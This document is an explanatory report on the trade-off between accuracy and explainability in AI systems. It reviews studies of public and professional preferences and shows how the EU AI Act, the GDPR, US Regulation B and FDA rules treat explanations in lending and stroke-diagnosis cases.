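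None of these authors would use explainability only to break ties. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) is closest to Vaassen, treating explainability as a prima facie duty that stronger duties can outweigh. Others doubt that people have a general right to an explanation. Brett Karlan and Henrik Kugelberg argue that such a right is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly targeted, according to MINT Research's *Paper in Philosophy and Phenomenological Research (2025)*.

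The applicant also has an interest in the bank getting the decision right. In the earlier invented example, the opaque model makes 80 errors per 1,000 decisions and the readable one makes 100. If half of the extra errors are wrongful refusals, choosing the readable model means wrongly refusing ten more people per 1,000 so that everyone refused can learn why. Those ten could reasonably object unless the bank gave them a real chance to appeal. Vredenburgh makes a similar point about rights in general, that an explanation cannot overturn a decision without an appeals process.

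## What do members of the public prefer when they have to choose?

If a bank uses a less accurate model so that it can explain its decisions, it may wrongly refuse more people. Researchers have asked the public whether they would accept such trade-offs. In some studies, most people put accuracy first for medical decisions but not for other kinds. In others, patients care more about explanations even in medicine. Much of the difference between these results comes from the options the researchers offered.

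### Two citizens' juries

In February 2019, two citizens' juries in Manchester and Coventry considered whether AI should explain its decisions even if that makes them less accurate. Each jury had 18 members of the public, whom the organisers selected to resemble the population of England. Over five days, the jurors heard expert evidence and then voted. They considered four uses of AI: diagnosing strokes, matching donated kidneys to patients, screening job applicants, and a criminal justice decision that depended on whether someone would reoffend.

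For each use, participants chose between the three combinations of accuracy and explanation in the stroke scenario described earlier. The first system followed rules written by experts, the second was a random forest and the third used deep learning. The table shows the votes van der Veer and colleagues report.

| Use | Below-expert accuracy, full explanation | Expert accuracy, partial explanation | Better than expert, no explanation |
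|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke diagnosis | 0 | 5 (14%) | 31 (86%) |
| Kidney matching | 1 (3%) | 2 (6%) | 33 (92%) |
| Recruitment | 7 (19%) | 20 (56%) | 9 (25%) |
| Criminal justice | 15 (42%) | 13 (36%) | 8 (22%) |

In the medical cases, jurors said the most accurate system would save lives and waste fewer kidneys. They saw little need to explain a stroke diagnosis, since patients don't normally get an explanation now. One group compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where "you just need to know that you won". In recruitment, jurors doubted there was a single best person for the job, and they wanted rejected applicants to learn how to improve. In criminal justice, they wanted offenders to know what to work on and people to be able to detect bias and challenge unfair decisions.

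Some jurors also doubted that AI could be accurate about crime at all. One wrote that AI could not discern something as abstract as the potential to reoffend, and another wrote that accuracy mattered less because the data were subjective. These jurors may not have thought they were giving up any accuracy when they voted for an explanation. Lazar's point that nobody can find out whether a detained defendant would have reoffended partly supports their doubt.

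The organisers had invented clearly different accuracy levels, so the jurors never considered a gap as small as the one in Pollack and colleagues' study of kidney placement. The witnesses for the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney and a support worker from a stroke charity, while those for the other cases were recruitment staff and criminal justice experts, not rejected applicants or defendants. This difference in witnesses may explain part of the contrast between medicine and the other fields.

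McGrath (2021), in *Accuracy and Explainability in Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that the juries' findings show ambivalence rather than a clear preference for accuracy. The answers about kidneys fit that reading, since 13 of the 36 jurors thought it very or fairly important for a patient to receive an explanation, but only 3 voted for a system that gave one.

### Rating explanations and trading them

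*Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports the same pattern from a larger project, with seven studies of 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In most of them, people rated from 1 to 5 how important it was for an AI system to be explainable, even if it performed accurately. In nationally representative samples from both countries, ratings averaged about 3.7 across a wide range of uses, and were about 1.5 points higher for high-stakes uses than for low-stakes ones. Another study varied the stakes within a single use, for example by making the flu mild or deadly when an AI decides who gets a vaccine. Ratings were 0.85 points higher when the stakes were high and 0.49 points higher when supplies were scarce.

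In two further studies, people traded accuracy against explainability by moving a slider between an AI that was "completely accurate" but "not at all explainable" and one that was "not at all accurate" but "completely explainable". In the larger study, 1,344 Americans did this for five decisions each. They showed a clear but modest preference for accuracy, with an average answer about a quarter of a standard deviation from the midpoint.

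High stakes and scarcity had made people rate explanations as more important, but when they had to choose, both moved them slightly further towards accuracy. Nussberger and colleagues call these effects extremely small, at 0.06 standard deviations for stakes and 0.03 for scarcity. An effect of 0.06 means that a randomly chosen answer about a high-stakes case would favour accuracy more than a randomly chosen answer about a low-stakes case only about 52% of the time.

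The ratings and the trade-offs are compatible. Someone worried about a deadly flu can rate both properties as more important, because rating one highly doesn't require giving up any of the other. The slider measures only which of the two they want more.

However, the slider results are a poor guide to what people would buy, because nobody would buy an AI that is never right, no matter how well it explained itself. Someone willing to give up two points of accuracy for a full explanation still has good reason to set the slider near the accurate end. Participants also read in the instructions that more explainable AI is often less accurate. The instructions defined accuracy by the number of mistakes, which the researchers think may have made accuracy more attractive. The jurors and the people using the slider were therefore both responding to an assumed conflict between accuracy and explainability,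 which may be small or absent for a given task.

In *Investigating choices regarding the accuracy-transparency trade-off of AI-based systems across contexts* (2025), Hunsicker, König and Langer used more specific options, though these still differed widely in accuracy. They asked 468 people, mostly in Britain, to choose a system on behalf of an organisation. The options were a system that was 75% accurate and fully transparent, one that was 85% accurate and partly transparent, and one that was 95% accurate with no transparency. The study's regression implies that about 43% of people chose the most accurate system for medicine, 31% for criminal justice, and 29% each for hiring and lending. People again favoured accuracy most in medicine, but the share choosing the most accurate system was half that in the juries. Roughly a quarter of those choosing for medicine took the fully transparent system,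 which made five times as many errors as the most accurate one.

Hunsicker and colleagues also varied the wording, telling half of the participants that a system was, say, 95% accurate and the other half that it was wrong 5% of the time. The researchers expected mentioning errors to push people towards accuracy, but the wording had no significant effect on which system they chose. However, people who read about accuracy had more trust in the system they chose and thought it more competent.

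### Surveys in which patients put explanations first

Respondents to a 2021 Danish survey gave explanations much more weight than accuracy. In *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ploug, Sundby and colleagues repeatedly asked 1,027 adults to choose between hospital AI systems that differed in six features. They used a statistical model to estimate how much each feature mattered in those choices. Whether a doctor was responsible for the final decision carried 46.8% of the total weight, explanation 27.3%, testing for discrimination 14.8% and performance 6.6%.

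A feature's weight in such a survey depends on the range of options offered. The systems in the Danish survey were as good as a doctor, somewhat better or significantly better, because Ploug and colleagues assumed that hospitals would not adopt anything worse. They acknowledge that including a worse system would probably have raised the weight of performance. The 6.6% therefore reflects how much respondents valued a system outperforming a doctor, not how much they valued avoiding a bad one.

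The survey's estimates can be used to compare options much like those the British jurors had. Each level of a feature has a score, and a system's appeal is the sum of its scores:

| Performance | Explanation | Total score |
|---|---|---|
| Significantly better than a doctor | None | 0.267 − 0.836 = −0.569 |
| As good as a doctor | Less than a doctor could give | −0.319 − 0.270 = −0.589 |
| As good as a doctor | As much as a doctor could give | −0.319 + 1.106 = 0.787 |

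The first two systems are practically tied among the Danes, whereas for stroke the jurors preferred the unexplained system to the partly explained one by 31 votes to 5. The Danes liked the third system much more, but the juries had no equivalent option because their fully explained systems were always less accurate than an expert. The Danes also had a lower standard for explanations. They wanted one as good as a doctor's, while a full explanation in the juries meant a complete trace of the reasoning.

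Skin patients had similar priorities in a survey by Haggenmüller and colleagues, reported in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*. Explainability had a weight of 26.6%, compared with 20.6% for diagnostic accuracy, and 41.6% of patients would not rely on an AI system if neither they nor their clinician could trace its decisions. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025), the largest survey, covered 13,806 patients in 43 countries and also found a preference for explainable AI.

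Two American surveys published in 2026 provide more evidence about what patients want alongside accuracy, but neither included explainability as a feature. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, asked 3,000 adults to choose between imaginary visits to have a rash diagnosed. An AI better than a specialist raised the chance that people would choose a visit by 32.5 percentage points, compared with one worse than a general practitioner. Having a clinician present raised it by 18.4 points, and FDA approval by 11.1. The effect of accuracy again depends on which levels are compared. Going from an AI as good as a general practitioner to one better than a specialist added only 13.4 points, less than the presence of a clinician.

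In the other survey, *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care*, Zhu, Stroud and colleagues showed 340 patients labels for a smartwatch that detects an irregular heartbeat. High accuracy, regulatory approval, a doctor's oversight and evidence of added value each raised the chance that patients would trust a device by 14 to 19 percentage points. The labels also stated whether the developer had validated the device on outside data, which is the closest any of these studies came to covering robustness. Such validation raised trust by only 2.8 points. Patients may have cared little about robustness, or they may not have understood what outside validation shows.

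### What professionals prefer

Clinicians also say they want explanations when they don't have to give up anything to get them. Van der Veer and colleagues cite a survey of 170 physicians in which 88% preferred explainable AI, but the physicians did not have to choose between explainability and accuracy. In *Intensive Care Unit Physicians’ Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Based Clinical Decision Support Tools*, 57 of 64 doctors wanted to see which factors contributed to a prediction.

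Clinicians were more willing to do without explanations when interviewers raised accuracy. Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues (2025), in *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation*, interviewed 23 British clinicians about software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). Most did not mind whether they could understand the algorithm as long as somebody guaranteed high accuracy. Some said there is no time to study a computer's reasoning in an emergency, or that their own judgement is partly instinct. A few wanted explanations so they would know an algorithm's weaknesses. The guarantee is a large assumption, because most of these clinicians distrusted the software they already had, which one called "wildly inaccurate".

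Clinicians' preferences may also depend on the case. The 14 critical-care experts in *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* valued explanations particularly in complex or unfamiliar situations.

Outside medicine, Ploug and colleagues cite a study of experts choosing AI to support aircraft turbine maintenance, in which performance had a weight of 61% and explainability 20%. Finance professionals interviewed for *Trade-offs in Financial AI* (2026) treated accuracy and legal compliance as essential, and said that ease of understanding determined whether a system was usable and worth adopting. They described minimum levels for several properties rather than ranking them.

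Professionals' stated preferences may not match what affects their decisions. *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* tested 86 intensive-care doctors and found no correlation between how useful they said the explanations were and whether the explanations changed their prescriptions.

### When decision-makers would rather not know

People may also avoid an explanation because of what it could reveal. In *Preference for Explainable AI*, the economist Alex Chan (2026) asked participants to act as loan officers for an American lender making real $10,000 loans. An AI rated one of two unemployed borrowers as low risk and the other as high risk. According to *Explanations on Mute*, a summary of the experiment by Harvard Business School's AI Institute, about 80% of participants chose to see the ratings but only about 45% chose to see an explanation.

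Participants were more likely to overrule the AI when an explanation showed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. Those who earned a bonus if the loan was repaid sought the ratings more often than participants with neutral pay, but in one version of the experiment they were also about ten percentage points more likely to skip the explanation. This difference in skipping almost disappeared when the explanations contained no demographic information, which suggests that they were avoiding evidence of discrimination rather than explanations in general.

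A second experiment found that people undervalue explanations even when fairness isn't at issue. The AI rated a loan as high risk, possibly because the borrower had been out of work for two years. Participants said how much they would pay to learn whether the employment gap was the reason. They then learned that the borrower had spent that time earning a professional certificate. This made the explanation more valuable, because participants could disregard the rating if the gap had caused it. Yet the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. It rose only when the researchers led them through this reasoning.

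The participants were playing a role, so real loan officers might behave differently. Still, the experiment is a good reason not to let a lender's demand for explanations determine how many it provides, because the lender may profit from not looking at them while the refused applicant is harmed.

### What preferences can settle

Ploug and colleagues give two reasons for policymakers to consider public preferences. Respect for autonomy favours policies that let people pursue their own interests, and elected governments are supposed to represent the public. Preferences are most useful for setting a weight such as Rudin's λ, because that choice depends on values. They also support van der Veer and colleagues' argument against a single rule for every field, since people chose differently for medicine in both studies that compared it with other uses.

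But a hospital can't learn from these preferences whether a particular purchase involves a trade-off between accuracy and explainability, or whether the explanations on offer are faithful. It has to check both before it can apply the preferences. If a readable model is as accurate as the opaque one, the jurors' votes are no reason to buy the opaque one.

A majority also can't give up a claim that belongs to someone else. If an applicant refused by a bank has a right to know why, as Vredenburgh argues, they keep that right even if most people would prefer the bank to use a more accurate model. Similarly, a patient who wants the most accurate diagnosis could object if a hospital withheld it because most patients like explanations. Hospitals can sometimes avoid this conflict. Van der Veer and colleagues suggest showing users the results of both a simple model and a complex one, which would let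 a patient and doctor decide which to follow. A parole board or a bank can't let each person choose the model used to assess them, so it has to choose one for everyone.

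## What does the law require of each property?

The European Union's AI Act sets minimum requirements for explainability, accuracy and robustness but does not rank them. American credit law requires a lender to give specific reasons for every refusal, however accurate its model is. The FDA clears medical software mainly on evidence of how well it performs.

### Four articles of the EU AI Act

The AI Act, adopted in 2024, has detailed requirements for systems it classes as high-risk. Some are high-risk because they are used for a purpose listed in Annex III, such as assessing whether a person is creditworthy. Others are high-risk because they are products, such as medical devices, that the laws listed in Annex I already regulate, or safety components of those products. The Act distinguishes providers, who develop or sell a system, from deployers, who use it.

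*Article 13* of the EU AI Act requires providers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must state the accuracy and robustness that deployers can expect, and any known circumstances that could change them. They must also describe features that help explain an output, but only "where applicable".

*Article 14* requires providers to design systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to interpret outputs correctly and to disregard or reverse them. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that oversight particularly targets risks that remain after a provider has met the other requirements. *Article 14* mentions interpretation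 tools but does not require evidence that they help, even though explanations made people accept more wrong advice in some experiments.

*Article 15* requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life. Providers must declare the accuracy level and how they measured it, and protect the system against attacks, including poisoned training data and inputs designed to cause mistakes. The Act gives no figures. *Recital 74* of its preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, says the right level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art. The appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* notes that the Act doesn't clearly define these terms.

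*Article 86* lets a person ask for an explanation of a decision that a deployer based on the output of a system listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

| Article | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What the duty covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider | Deployer | Information for interpreting outputs, including stated accuracy |
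| 14 | Provider, partly through measures the deployer carries out | Overseer, and people at risk | The ability to interpret, override and stop the system |
| 15 | Provider | Everyone the system affects | Appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity |
| 86 | Deployer | Person affected by a decision | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision |

None of these articles specifies which requirement should give way if two conflict. A provider must meet all of them and can then choose how to trade the properties off above the minimum. The Act's product rules are more specific about accuracy than about explanation, since every high-risk system must come with a stated accuracy level. But individuals can demand an explanation under Article 86, and they have no matching right to an accurate output.

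It is less clear whether an opaque network can meet Article 13. Under *Recital 72*, in the preamble, deployers should be able to understand how the system works, which nobody fully can with a large network. But the preamble only guides interpretation, and the article itself requires that deployers be able to interpret the output. *Transparency and Provision of Information*, the appliedAI Institute's guide for engineers, treats explainability techniques as a way to comply, which is a reasonable but unofficial reading.

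### When the high-risk rules apply

Articles 13 to 15 do not apply to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply to Annex III systems from 2 August 2026, but an amending law known as the digital omnibus, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them a few days before that date. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I products such as medical devices. The amending law did not change the wording of Articles 13, 14, 15 or 86.

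The main reason for the delay was a lack of technical standards, which are supposed to tell providers in detail how to comply. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard on quality management. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) argues that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the omnibus allowed more time without fixing this.

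Many systems may escape the rules for longer. The omnibus text published by the Council of the EU (2026) exempts high-risk systems already on the market or in use when the rules start to apply, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A private bank that introduces an opaque credit model in November 2027 could therefore keep it without meeting Articles 13 to 15. Updating the model might end the exemption, since the text doesn't specify whether retraining on new data counts as a significant design change.

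Article 86 is in a different chapter, so it applies from the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. FPF's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the omnibus did not change that date. But the right probably has little effect so far, because it covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. Read literally, the exemption for existing systems also exempts them from the whole Act, including Article 86. An applicant refused in December 2026 would do better to rely on older law.

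### What data protection law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has applied across the EU since 2018, regardless of the AI Act's dates. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. When an organisation relies on the contract or consent exception, it must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

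Article 15 of the GDPR lets people find out what data an organisation holds about them. It also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in the automated decisions covered by Article 22, and about those decisions' likely consequences. Lawyers argued for years about whether this meant a general description of the system or an explanation of the individual result.

The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question on 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. SmarterArticles' *The Hollow Explanation* (2026) recounts that a mobile phone operator refused a customer, known as CK, a contract for ten euros a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had rated her credit too low. She asked Dun & Bradstreet how it had reached the result. She could ask the scoring company as well as the operator because the Court had held in 2023 that producing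 a score is itself an automated decision if a lender or other business draws strongly on it.

The Court ruled that CK was entitled to an account of the "procedure and principles actually applied", clear enough for her to understand which of her data the company had used and how. Neither the algorithm nor a detailed description of every step would be enough, because she could not be expected to understand them. The Court suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough, which is close to a counterfactual explanation.

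Dun & Bradstreet argued that its method was a trade secret. The Court held that a company that claims this must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the person's and decides how much the person may see. A national law can't rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret is at stake. The procedure for trade secrets doesn't help a company whose model is too complex to explain. The Court also didn't suggest that a more accurate model needs less explanation.

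Some researchers doubt that explanation methods can provide what the Court requires. SmarterArticles cites a Polish legal scholar who calls technical explanations a "regulatory fiction", and three German researchers who argue that the most popular methods can't show whether a decision was wrong. The second criticism is important, but the right is still useful. Someone who learns that the company used a debt she has already repaid can see the mistake herself, and the GDPR entitles her to have it corrected.

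The Commission has also proposed rewording Article 22 as part of a wider package. According to usd's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the package is still going through the legislative process, and agreement is expected in the first half of 2027.

### Why American lenders must give reasons

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, Regulation B, require a lender to notify an applicant of a refusal within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The lender must either state its specific reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Citing internal policy or the applicant's failure to reach the required score is not enough.

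The official commentary on Regulation B sets out what counts as a reason:

- The reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered or scored.
- The lender may not leave out a factor that was a principal reason, even if the applicant would not see its connection with repaying a loan.
- The lender does not have to say how or why a factor counted against the applicant. It can write "length of residence" without adding that the applicant had moved too recently.
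- More than four reasons are unlikely to help the applicant.

Regulation B doesn't mention explainability or prohibit any type of model. But a lender can't lawfully use a model to refuse people if it can't identify the principal reasons for each refusal. It could still use the model to approve people, since it doesn't have to give reasons for approving an application on the terms requested. The regulation sets no general minimum for accuracy. A lender has to show that its scoring system is statistically sound only if it wants to use an applicant's age as a predictive factor.

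The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which administers Regulation B, applied these rules to complex algorithms in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender cannot excuse a missing explanation by arguing that its technology is too complicated or opaque to understand. It added that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model, so a lender using them must be able to confirm their accuracy. In 2023 it said that lenders may not pick the nearest reason from the bureau's sample form if it does not reflect the actual reason for the decision.

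A CFPB circular gives the bureau's interpretation of the law and creates no duty of its own. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender should check whether a circular has been withdrawn before citing it. Even if it has, the lender must still give a refused applicant specific and accurate reasons, because that duty comes from the statute, Regulation B and its commentary.

### One refused loan

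The woman who wanted $20,000 to train as a nurse would have different rights under the two legal systems. Suppose first that an American bank's opaque model rejected her application mainly because of her postcode, but the bank wrote to her that her debts were too high. That notice breaks the law because it does not give the actual reason, even if her debts would have justified a refusal. A lawful notice would give her location as the main reason, and she would then have grounds to ask whether the bank is discriminating.

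Suppose instead that the old $8,000 debt caused the refusal. The bank must give her debts as the reason. If the figure came from a credit report, a separate law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires the bank to identify the agency that supplied it and tell her that she can get a free copy of the report and dispute errors. This serves her first aim, correcting her file, quite well. It helps less with her next application, because the bank doesn't have to say how much less debt would have been enough. The bank also doesn't have to defend its rule.

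In the EU, the GDPR would let her ask for her data, have the debt corrected and learn how the model had used it. If the bank answered with a counterfactual, she would also learn what to change. But the bank might argue that a loan officer made the decision, not the model, and Article 22 might then not apply. That argument would be weak if the officer merely signed the model's recommendation.

The EU's 2023 Consumer Credit Directive covers this gap by giving consumers rights whenever a credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a person also takes part. Member states were due to apply it from 20 November 2026. Under the directive, she could ask for a clear explanation of the assessment, give her own view and have the bank review its decision. Article 86 of the AI Act will eventually cover decisions with human involvement too, but only where other EU law does not already provide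 the same right. This is one reason AlgoSoc expects Article 86 to have limited practical effect.

Buijsman proposes letting the model approve clear cases and having officers decide the rest. An American bank that did this would still have to give some explanation of its model. Under the commentary on Regulation B, if a scoring system neither approves nor refuses an application and a person then rejects it, the reasons given must come from both stages. The bank would therefore have to tell the nurse why the model did not approve her, as well as why the officer refused.

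### One stroke device

For medical devices, the main question is whether the product works. Babic and colleagues noted that the FDA clears most AI devices as substantially equivalent to one already on the market. A new kind of device with low or moderate risk can go through a separate review, and later products can then claim equivalence to it. In 2018, the FDA used this route to authorise ContaCT, Viz.ai's software that alerts specialists to a suspected stroke.

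The resulting regulation requires a developer of such software to test its standalone performance, using a protocol fixed in advance, and to report measures such as sensitivity and specificity. The test must include enough patients from important groups, and enough scans made in different ways, to estimate performance for each. The developer must also show that the software makes triage effective, for example by getting urgent scans reviewed sooner. These requirements cover accuracy and part of robustness. They don't require a test at each hospital that buys the product, which matters because the CINA network's sensitivity varied so much between hospitals.

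The FDA requires the developer to describe the algorithm's inputs, outputs, main components and limitations. A developer can document the design of a neural network this way without being able to explain any single alarm. The same requirements apply to the density rule and the neural network, so a method gains no regulatory advantage from being readable.

Adding an explanation can increase the evidence a developer needs. The regulation for triage software covers only products that do not mark or highlight a location on the original image. If the vendor added a saliency map to point doctors to the suspected clot, the product could move into a category for software that helps detect and diagnose disease, where the developer has to show that doctors read scans better with the software than without it. This requirement is sensible because it tests whether the whole product is useful, not just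 whether it has an explanation.

Explainability matters more for software that avoids FDA regulation. Under a 2016 law, software that gives recommendations to health professionals is not a medical device if it meets several conditions. One is that the professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation, so they don't have to rely mainly on the software. An explainable program that recommends drugs from a patient's records might qualify, but stroke software can't, because the exemption excludes software that analyses medical images. In 2024 the FDA and its Canadian and British counterparts published non-binding principles that encourage developers to share information about a model's logic.

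In the EU, the stroke network must already pass the clinical evaluation required by medical device law. Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* confirms that medical devices remain among the high-risk products that must meet the AI Act's requirements by 2 August 2028. The omnibus lets the Commission limit Articles 13 to 15 for devices where device law gives equivalent protection, and the Commission must specify these cases by August 2027. Device law covers safety and performance in detail but contains little on interpreting individual outputs, so Article 15 looks easier to limit than Article 13.

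A patient will usually have no right to an explanation under Article 86, because that right covers systems listed in Annex III and most medical devices fall under Annex I. Stroke software might be an exception, since Annex III lists systems for triaging emergency patients. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions will rarely help either, because a doctor normally decides the treatment.

### What each law counts as an explanation

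None of these texts requires a model that a person can work through by hand. They differ in who must understand the explanation and whether it must accurately reflect the model. The table's last column is an interpretation of the wording, since most of the texts do not mention post-hoc explanations.

| Legal text | What it treats as an explanation | Would a post-hoc explanation be enough? |
|---|---|---|
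| AI Act, Article 13 | Information that lets the deployer interpret an output | Probably, if deployers can use it |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Whatever lets an overseer interpret outputs correctly | Only if it does not mislead the overseer |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI's role and the main elements of the decision | Unclear |
| GDPR, Article 15, after C-203/22 | The data used and the method actually applied, in terms the person can understand | Yes, if it is faithful and clear |
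| Regulation B | The principal reasons for the refusal | Yes, if the lender can show it names the real reasons |
| FDA rule for stroke triage | A description of the algorithm for the regulator | Not required |

Article 86 is the hardest to classify because the "main elements" of a decision could mean either the facts that produced it or the grounds on which the bank defends it. *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer organisation BEUC, argues that Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. That favours reading "main elements" as the facts that produced the decision, because the nurse can't challenge the use of her postcode if nobody tells her about it.

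Regulation B and the GDPR both require an explanation that is faithful to the decision, but neither sets a test for faithfulness. When attribution methods disagree about the main reason for a refusal, the lender can't simply report the more respectable reason. It would have to investigate, for instance by rerunning the model with a different postcode, and keep evidence of the result. With an additive model, it could read each factor's contribution directly and would only have to choose what to compare the applicant with. A readable model therefore gives a lender a legal advantage that it doesn't give the maker of a stroke device.
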